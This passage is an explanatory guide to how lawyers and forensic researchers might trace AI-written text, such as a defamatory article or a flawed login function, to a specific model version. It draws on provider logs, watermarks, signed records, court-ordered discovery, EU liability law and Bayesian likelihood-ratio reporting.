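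The search became less accurate as the collection grew. When the number of stored outputs rose from 1 million to 15 million, the share of paraphrases it detected fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text resembling books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text resembling Wikipedia. A popular chatbot writes far more than 15 million answers, and many of them cover the same subjects. The search also worked poorly on short texts, detecting fewer than a quarter of 20-word paraphrases and becoming reliable at about 50 words.

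A false match could do more damage here than in other tests because it would include an exact version and time. If the service wrongly matched a human-written article to an output from Claude Opus 5.5 on 3 October, the result would look much more convincing than "probably Claude". The lawyer should therefore ask to see the matching passage.

A later survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%. It adds that nobody knows whether the search missed texts with the same meaning or the repeated paraphrasing changed the meaning.

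Other researchers have tried to do without the company's log. The detector in *SEFD* (2024) builds its own collection, adding each incoming text that looks AI-generated and doesn't resemble anything already stored. It assumes that an original always arrives before its paraphrase. *FAID* (2025) compares each text with a database of labelled examples, and researchers can add the output of new models to it. Such collections can show that an article resembles a known text, but they can't supply the prompt or the time unless they happen to contain the output that the website's owner received.

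Storage is not the main obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search a month of it in 130 seconds. Even so, the text detectors that Anthropic and OpenAI have described don't search past conversations, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU's code of practice leaves logging optional.

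### What a complete log would settle

Song and Shahabi turn their ledger, the imagined log of every prompt and response, into an exact test. A selection rule decides which passages of each response count as attributable, and A_t is the set of all those passages up to time t. The rule for a submitted text z is then:

z is attributable at time t if some passage in A_t differs from z in at most r places

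The number r sets how much editing the test tolerates. Given the ledger and the rule, the answer is yes or no, with no probability involved.

The answer to a lookup can change from no to yes as the ledger grows. Suppose the accountant pastes the false article into ChatGPT to ask for advice, and the reply repeats one of its paragraphs. A lookup the next day would find that paragraph among ChatGPT's outputs, even though ChatGPT played no part in writing the article. An investigator therefore has to ignore any entry made after the article was published.

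The same problem can arise before publication. A user can tell a model to copy any text, such as a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page will be in the ledger. Song and Shahabi require a selection rule that rejects passages the model was very likely to write in response to the prompt. If the website's owner wrote the article alone and asked Claude to fix the spelling, a search of Claude's outputs would find nearly the whole article, but it would be clear from the prompt that the owner had supplied the accusations.

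A strict rule like this would also reject much ordinary code, including a login function that was almost entirely determined by the contributor's request and the surrounding files.

Song and Shahabi assume a single unchanging model, so their test identifies a provider rather than a version. A provider could extend the test by adding the version's identifier to every entry. A short function might still match entries from two versions, and the investigator would then need the time or the user's account to choose between them.

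An ordinary watermark detector can at best give the same yes or no as the ledger. It can't give the prompt or the time, because the company sets the key before the first conversation.

Some detectors don't meet even that standard. Song and Shahabi examine a design whose detector has to tolerate extra changes, because adding the watermark to ordinary prose already distorts the hidden pattern. If someone asks the model for random digits, the pattern comes out perfectly, so that person can change more of the output than the ledger's rule allows and the detector will still accept it. For such cases, they suggest judging a detector against two rules. It should accept everything a strict rule attributes to the provider and reject everything a lenient rule excludes.

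### Why the entry may be missing

Real logs are much less complete than the ledger. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them and then normally removed them within 30 days. It generally kept API requests for up to 30 days. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise.

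A harm can take much longer than these periods to appear. If a contributor used an API to write the login function in April and an intruder exploited that function in December, the developer would probably have deleted the entry in May. The website's owner could delete the chat on the day the accountant's first letter arrived, and the company might erase its own copy a month later.

Some customers arrange for the provider to store nothing. Song and Shahabi list this "zero data retention", the risk of leaks and the burden of complying with data-protection law as reasons why a ledger is unrealistic. If the contributor's employer had such an arrangement, the provider would have no record of the conversation.

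Open-weight models have no central log, because anyone can run them on their own computer. A company that hosts one may have a log, but the model's developer does not. When a user reaches a model through a reseller, the developer's records may show only the reseller's account, and the reseller's records may name the wrong model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial resellers in which 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

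A search can also wrongly attribute human text to the model, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest that companies search the training data as well, and treat any text found in both places as probably memorised.

Other users' privacy limits what a company can safely reveal. Someone could submit guesses about a neighbour's illness to find out whether the neighbour had discussed it with a chatbot. Krishna and colleagues propose restricting the service to trusted users, limiting the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. A yes-or-no answer would withhold the version and time, which a third party needs most. A better compromise might be to give an approved investigator the version and date, but not the conversation.

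A company could also delete conversations on schedule and keep only a content fingerprint, the model version and the time. An exact fingerprint would reveal little about a long text to anyone who didn't already have it, but a fingerprint that still matches after the text is edited reveals more about the original.

Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text could justify overriding a user's deletion request under the EU's data-protection law, partly because the law makes an exception for legal claims. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a conversation that is already in dispute, but a much weaker one for keeping everyone's conversations in case one becomes evidence.

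Finally, the developer has an interest in the result. Krishna and colleagues point out that a log could help a company prove its innocence if someone blames it for malicious text. But the company would be searching its own records, perhaps while facing a claim for damages, and the accountant couldn't check a reply of "no match". The accountant's lawyer should ask which dates, products and customers the search covered before giving that reply any weight.

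### Signed receipts and independent custody

Cryptography can make records harder to alter or deny. In Guan's proposal, AEX, a provider attaches a signed receipt to each API response. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, so anyone with the originals can later check that the provider signed that pair.

Guan says that a receipt doesn't prove which weights ran, or that there was no hidden system prompt. It could still be useful evidence of the version, because API responses commonly include a model name. The signature would cover that name, so the provider could not later deny having named that version.

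The user, not the accountant, would hold such a receipt. A website owner who expected a lawsuit would have little reason to produce it. The receipt also covers the response exactly as the provider sent it, so if the article had been edited, the owner would have to produce the original text too.

In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller record that both the user and the provider sign. Each entry contains the prompt, the answer, any uploaded files, the time and the model's settings, including its identifier. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old answer would break the chain after it. If the user deletes a conversation, a hash remains to show that something was there. In a prototype, the extra data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

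These records would address a weakness in current evidence. Xing and colleagues note that people can easily forge screenshots or edit exported chats, and that providers control the copies on their own servers. But if a provider enters the wrong model identifier at the start, the record will be false even though its signature is valid.

If nobody trusts the provider, an independent custodian could help. Each day, the provider could combine the hashes of that day's log entries into a single hash and deposit it with a court-approved custodian, who would never see a conversation. If the provider later disclosed an entry, it could prove that the entry was in that day's log by supplying a short chain of hashes, about 30 for a log of a billion entries. This method would expose later changes to the log, but not entries that the provider had left out from the beginning.

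### Getting records through a court

A company usually won't search its logs just because a third party asks, but a court can order it to. The best-known example is the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI in New York.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* quotes the order and describes the court's concern that evidence was being lost. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, so the order did not permanently change how long the company keeps conversations.

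In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *Special Edition*, 2025). OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

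Stein's reasons show how a court can protect other users without refusing access. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists three safeguards he accepted: the limited number of logs, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting how the plaintiffs could use the logs.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) says these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles. A claimant who suspects one model version could similarly ask for logs from the weeks when that version was in use.

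A large sample suits a copyright claim, which concerns how often something happens, but it is unlikely to contain the one conversation that produced the accountant's article. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues used a figure of 2 billion ChatGPT visits a month. If that rate held throughout those two years, a sample of 20 million would include about one in 2,400.

A California case involves specific conversations. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI. Like the accountant, they are third parties, because they took no part in the shooter's chats.

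On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep those chats secret and ordered their release on 8 December. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the permitted redactions cover advice on weapons and tactics, and some identifying details. OpenAI had also unsuccessfully invoked the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may disclose the contents of users' communications.

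The accountant's position is harder than that of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who knew whose conversations they wanted and had sued OpenAI. The accountant doesn't know whose conversations to request and would more naturally sue the website's owner. A provider that isn't a defendant could raise the Stored Communications Act again, and the ruling doesn't guarantee that the argument would fail.

The owner's chat account may therefore be the easier source. A court can order the owner to produce the chat, and Xing and colleagues describe US cases against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which families used complete conversations as evidence. The accountant's lawyer should also write to the likely provider immediately, asking it to preserve records from the relevant dates, and seek a court order if it won't agree. The letter should specifically ask for the model identifier, system prompt and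 settings, because the company might otherwise supply only the text of the chat.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, a new directive on liability for defective products, Directive 2024/2853, will make some evidence easier to obtain. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud.

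The release date of a model version could therefore affect which rules apply. A version that reached the market in November 2026 would seem to fall under the old rules. A substantially modified product can count as a new one, but courts have not yet decided whether replacing the model behind an existing chatbot is a substantial modification.

Under Article 9, claimants must present enough facts and evidence to make their claim for compensation plausible. A court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. For a claim about an AI system, that could include logs and the identity of the version. The article doesn't require companies to keep logs.

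Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it contains several presumptions that help:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
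| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a company refuses to hand over its logs, the court may presume that its product was defective, so the claimant could win without ever learning which version caused the harm.

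The directive wouldn't help the accountant or the shop owner much. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation alone, so the accountant would need to prove another harm, such as a diagnosed illness. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, such as the shop's customer records.

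The login library is probably outside the directive too, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a library into a product it sells can still be liable. If the same flaw let an intruder tamper with a home heating system and injure someone, the injured person could sue the system's manufacturer, whose development records might then show which model version wrote the code.

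### Whether incident reports name the version

Laws on reporting AI incidents could put the model version on record without a lawsuit, but the main ones don't clearly require developers to report it. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, a developer's report of a "critical safety incident" must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute doesn't list the model version among these items, and it requires reports only for much more serious events than a false article or a stolen customer list.

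The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A separate code of practice for those providers lists "the model involved" among the details to record, and calls for an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident. A careful provider following the code should identify the exact version, though the code doesn't expressly require it. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, sets deadlines for reports but doesn't list the version as a required detail.

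These reports go to public authorities, and victims have no general right to read them. A third party who reports a harm directly to the developer can include the model version if they know it. If they don't, the product's name and the time of the conversation may be enough for the developer to look it up, as long as the report arrives before the log entry expires.

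## Weighing the evidence and saying how far it reaches

If the accountant's lawyer can't get the developer's records, the lawyer has to rely on tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a university researcher runs a style classifier on the article, and it attributes the article to one model version. In tests on articles of known origin, the classifier attributed to that version 80% of the articles the version had written and 2% of articles from all other sources, human or AI. These rates are invented, and optimistic for a test that has to distinguish closely related versions.

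### From a test result to a probability

The lawyer might conclude that the classifier is 80% or even 98% likely to be right, but the answer also depends on the base rate. Suppose the version wrote 3% of the anonymous articles that appeared on small websites that year. For 10,000 such articles, the results would be:

| | Classifier names the version | Classifier doesn't name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
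| The version wrote the article | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Another source wrote it | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 434 | 9,566 | 10,000 |

The classifier attributes 434 articles to the version, 240 of them correctly, so the probability that the version wrote the accountant's article is about 55%. The detectors of agents' commits had low precision for the same reason.

Release dates can raise this probability. If models released after the accountant's article appeared wrote half of the other 9,700 articles, the lawyer can exclude that half. At the same error rate, the remaining 4,850 articles produce 97 false matches instead of 194, and the probability rises to 240/337, or about 71%. But the error rate may be different among the remaining articles. If all 194 false matches came from older versions of the same model, which the dates don't exclude, the probability would still be 55%.

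The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the version wrote the article than if another source did. Here it is 0.80/0.02, or 40. Multiplying the odds before the test, 3 to 97, by 40 gives odds of 120 to 97, which is again a probability of about 55%.

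The 3% is the least reliable number in this calculation, since nobody counts which versions write anonymous accusations. The table shows how much it affects the result when the likelihood ratio is 40.

| Version's share of comparable articles | Probability that it wrote this one |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 3% | 55% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 94% |

Lowering the starting figure from 3% to 2% is enough to make the version less likely than not to be the source. But if the website's owner pays for a subscription to that developer's chatbot, a much higher starting figure would be reasonable.

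A ratio of 40 means odds of 40 to 1 that the version wrote the article, or a probability of 98%, only if the version was as likely as all the other sources combined before the test. Readers can easily miss this condition.

### What can make the calculation wrong

The 2% false-positive rate covers only the sources that the researcher tested. Suppose the researcher overlooked a model that writes much like the suspected version, as Kimi K3 writes like Claude. If this model wrote 200 of the 10,000 articles and the classifier attributes 80% of them to the suspected version, that adds 160 false matches. The probability that a match is correct falls from 55% to about 41%. A method that can return "none of these" should help, but such methods need good examples of the known candidates. With only three to five training books per model, Shetty and colleagues found that the scores of strong methods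 dropped by up to 90% when the true author was missing from the training data. Investigators will often have few examples of a newly released version.

A second classifier may add much less evidence than it appears to. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, a second match would raise the probability from 55% to 98%. But two classifiers that measure the same habits of style tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second one agrees with 90% of the first one's correct matches and 60% of its false ones. The second match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability to only 65%.

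General-purpose models also rely on much the same clues. When Desai and colleagues asked several models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and why, pairs of models largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. Agreement among three chatbots therefore supports a conclusion much less than agreement among three separate kinds of evidence.

An investigator can also count the same date as evidence twice. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. If a chatbot has already used a text's date this way, the investigator shouldn't add the models' release dates as though they were new evidence. The effect is probably small, because changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose.

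A watermark test depends less on style, but it may identify only the developer, not the version, if all the developer's models carry the same mark. Suppose they do, and 120 of the classifier's 194 false matches came from other versions by the same developer. Even a perfect watermark test would remove only the other 74, and the probability for the exact version would rise to 240/360, or about 67%.

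Testing more versions raises the chance of a false match, just as testing more watermark keys does. The researcher should report the results for every version tested. If two versions match equally well and were equally likely before the test, neither can be more than 50% likely to be the source.

The number of candidates also affects how to read an accuracy figure. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the open model Gemma attributed texts to human authors without seeing samples of their writing. It was right 43.3% of the time with 3 candidates and 8.0% with 15. Random guessing would have been right about 33% and 7% of the time, so Gemma was barely better than chance in either test.

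Finally, the researcher may have measured the error rates on unedited text. Editing usually makes a classifier less accurate, as Modarres and colleagues found with paraphrased answers. If the website's owner rewrote the article, the classifier's rates might be 50% and 4% instead of 80% and 2%. The likelihood ratio would then be 12.5, and the probability would be 28%. The best remedy is to measure the rates again on articles edited in a similar way.

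### False and planted evidence

These calculations assume that nobody has tried to mislead the investigator. Every kind of evidence about a model version can be false, although some kinds are much harder to fake than others.

| Evidence | How it could be false | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Anyone who writes the commit message can type one | A record from the company that ran the model |
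| Style | A person or another model can imitate it | Evidence that doesn't depend on style |
| Watermark | Someone may have copied the mark to blame another company's model | A log entry for the same text |
| Regeneration test | The prompt may be invented | The original chat |
| Screenshot or exported chat | The owner may have edited it | The provider's own copy |
| Developer's log | The developer may have changed or omitted an entry | Signed receipts, or hashes that an independent custodian holds |

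False evidence can arise without malice. A contributor who dislikes free advertising may put a made-up name in a commit trailer, as one kernel maintainer suggested. A distilled model can imitate its teacher's style without anyone intending to deceive.

The possibility of forgery limits how strong a piece of evidence can be. Suppose a watermark detector finds the mark in 80% of the developer's articles and makes a random error in only one in a million other articles. The likelihood ratio would be 800,000. But if one in a thousand of those other articles carries a copied mark, the ratio falls to about 800. Reducing the random errors further would barely help, because forgery would cause nearly all the false positives. Forgery is also likely to be more common in a bitter dispute than in ordinary text, so an investigator should ask who could have altered the artifact and who would benefit from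 the result.

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a trailer. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text, and anyone can check that code with a matching public key. If a single character changes, the check fails. Unless someone has stolen the key, a valid signature shows who signed the text and that it hasn't changed since.

Many programmers sign their commits, but a signature doesn't show that the text is true. A programmer who typed the wrong model name into a commit's trailer would still produce a valid signature. A signature could show which version wrote the login function only if it came from the company that ran the model and covered both the code and the version's name. Even then, the user might have supplied the harmful part.

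### How forensic scientists express the strength of evidence

Examiners of fibres, footprints and voices have long had to explain uncertain matches to courts. Under a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which NIST, the US standards agency, quotes, examiners should assign a likelihood ratio and assess the value of their findings, without giving an opinion on which side is right. The researcher following this guideline would report the ratio of 40 and not the probability of 55%, because the 55% also depends on how common the version is and on the other facts of the case, which the court has to judge.

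A classifier's score needs to be calibrated before it can be used as a likelihood ratio. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), no method for checking who wrote a disputed document produces well-calibrated ratios without a separate calibration step. To calibrate the score for the accountant's article, the researcher would run the classifier on many articles of known origin and count how often each score occurs for the suspected version and for other sources.

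*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* warns that a ratio based only on a method's general performance ignores the features of the item in question. Suppose half of the classifier's correct matches have high scores, but only a tenth of its false ones do. A high-scoring match then has a ratio of 0.40/0.002, or 200, and a low-scoring one has a ratio of 0.40/0.018, or about 22. With the same 3% starting share, the probabilities are 86% and 41%. Ignoring the scores would give every match the average probability of 55%.

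The international standard for forensic science, ISO 21043, appeared in 2025. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that examiners have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. Here, that would mean testing the methods on short, edited web articles with invented accusations. Tests on long answers straight from an API would be a poor substitute.

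The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives examples of ratios expressed as a single number, as a range such as 10 to 100, and as a phrase such as "moderate support". A range suits the accountant's case, because the ratio could be from about 12 to 40, depending on how much the owner edited the article.

Verbal labels can overstate the strength of evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, although the calculated ratio was only about 27. According to the paper, that phrase normally means a ratio between 10,000 and 1,000,000 on the ENFSI scale. The classifier's ratio of 40 would also fall far below that range.

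Vague wording is also dangerous. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) note in *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* that ambiguous conclusions have contributed to miscarriages of justice. One of their examples is a footprint that "could have come from" the suspect's shoe. Similarly, almost any English article could have come from Claude Opus 5.5, so a court would learn almost nothing from a report worded that way.

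Sometimes the researcher won't have enough data to calculate a ratio. *Current state*, a paper on DNA evidence, reports ENFSI's position that no assessment is then possible. The UK's forensic regulator allows an expert to assess the evidence in words where appropriate. ENFSI's stricter rule seems better for naming a model version, since experts have little experience of checking such judgements against the truth.

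### What courts and universities have accepted

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be based on reliable methods that have been reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule applies when a testifying expert relies on AI, but doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Rule 702 would therefore apply if the accountant's lawyer hired the researcher as a witness, but it might not if the lawyer only offered a printout of a chatbot's guess about who wrote the article.

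The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft's accompanying note lists questions for judges, and several apply directly to model attribution:

- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case?
- Have organisations independent of the developer evaluated it?
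- Can the opposing side get access to the system?
- Can someone reproduce or audit the result?

A watermark detector that only the developer and a few approved organisations can use might do badly on access, even if it is very accurate. According to the note, systems whose results nobody can explain are also a concern, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that concern.

The rule is not in force. In May 2026, the advisory committee held back the revised draft for further study, and Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee above it also decided not to act in June. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

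The committee has also drafted a rule on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), to keep in reserve. A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it could apply to a chat transcript generated with AI but not to a false commit trailer typed by hand.

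University disputes give some idea of how courts treat AI-text detectors. Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay after the detector Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the court annulled the university's finding and ordered it to clear Newby's record.

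The court relied partly on an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the finding, which the court thought undermined the accusation. It also found that the university had ignored the two contrary results, denied Newby an adviser, and let the official who issued the decision handle the appeal. It didn't decide whether Turnitin was accurate. The university should have considered the contrary results, but they wouldn't have settled the matter either, because nobody established the error rates of any of the three detectors on essays like Newby's.

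The student ombudsman for England and Wales has taken a similar approach. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the ombudsman upheld a complaint because a university hadn't properly considered the student's evidence, including the planning of the essay. Institutions have also won such cases. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* says a school in Hingham and the University of Minnesota succeeded because they combined a detector's result with human judgement and a fair process.

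None of these disputes depended on which model version had written the student's work. Proving the exact version is harder, and a lawyer who tries to should expect at least as many questions about the other evidence.

### Writing the conclusion

A useful report on the article would cover these points:

| Point | What to write |
|---|---|
| Level reached | AI or human, developer, model family or exact version |
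| Candidates | Which sources the investigator tested, which ones the evidence excludes, and why |
| Error rates | The rates, the kind of text that produced them, and whether it was edited |
| Strength | A likelihood ratio or a range |
| Causation | Whether anyone has compared how other versions respond to the same request |

For the accountant, the researcher's conclusion might read:

> The classifier attributed the article to version X, as it does for about 80% of version X's articles and 2% of articles from the other sources on the attached list. This result is about 40 times as probable if version X wrote the article as if one of those sources did. These rates come from unedited articles, and the ratio could be nearer 12 if someone rewrote this one. The list leaves out versions released after the article appeared, and the test may fail if another model is missing from it. The test doesn't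 show who supplied the accusations, and nobody has tested whether other versions would have written them.

The lawyer can add the 55% probability in a separate calculation that shows where the 3% starting figure came from. If someone later runs a regeneration test, the report should give the result for each plausible request and describe the excess fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation.

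The reporting part of ISO's *Forensic sciences* standard (2025) calls for complete, unambiguous and impartial reports. But *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* advises experts to address significant limitations without discussing every possible source of uncertainty. The report on the article should clearly cover possible editing and missing candidates, but probably not the tiny differences between a provider's chips.

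### Naming the wrong version or naming none

Whether 55% is enough depends on what the lawyer plans to do. Let W be the cost of naming the wrong version and N the cost of naming none when the suspected version was responsible. Naming the version is worthwhile if its probability, p, is high enough:

p > W / (W + N)

If a public accusation against the wrong version would do nine times as much harm as saying nothing, the lawyer needs a probability above 90%, and both 55% and 71% fall well short. A letter asking the developer to preserve its records does very little harm if the guess is wrong, while the records could disappear if the lawyer waits. If waiting would do four times as much harm as a mistaken letter, a probability above 20% is enough to justify sending the letter.

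If the accountant names the wrong version, the developer may spend months investigating it while the version responsible goes on producing false quotations. The accountant could also lose credibility. Desai and colleagues consider it far worse to accuse a human writer falsely than to miss an AI-written text, and the same caution makes sense before blaming a version in public.

Staying silent can also do harm, especially if a faulty version is still hurting people. The lawyer can often reduce both risks by giving a less precise answer. If 120 of the 194 false matches came from other versions by the same developer, then 360 of the 434 matches identify the right developer. That makes the probability 83% for the developer, compared with 55% for the exact version, so the lawyer could write to the company with reasonable confidence and ask which version was responsible.

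The shop owner needs much less evidence to look for other flaws than to assign blame. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular version wrote the login function. That is too low to blame the version for the stolen customer records, but checking the other login code it wrote might take an afternoon and could prevent a second theft.
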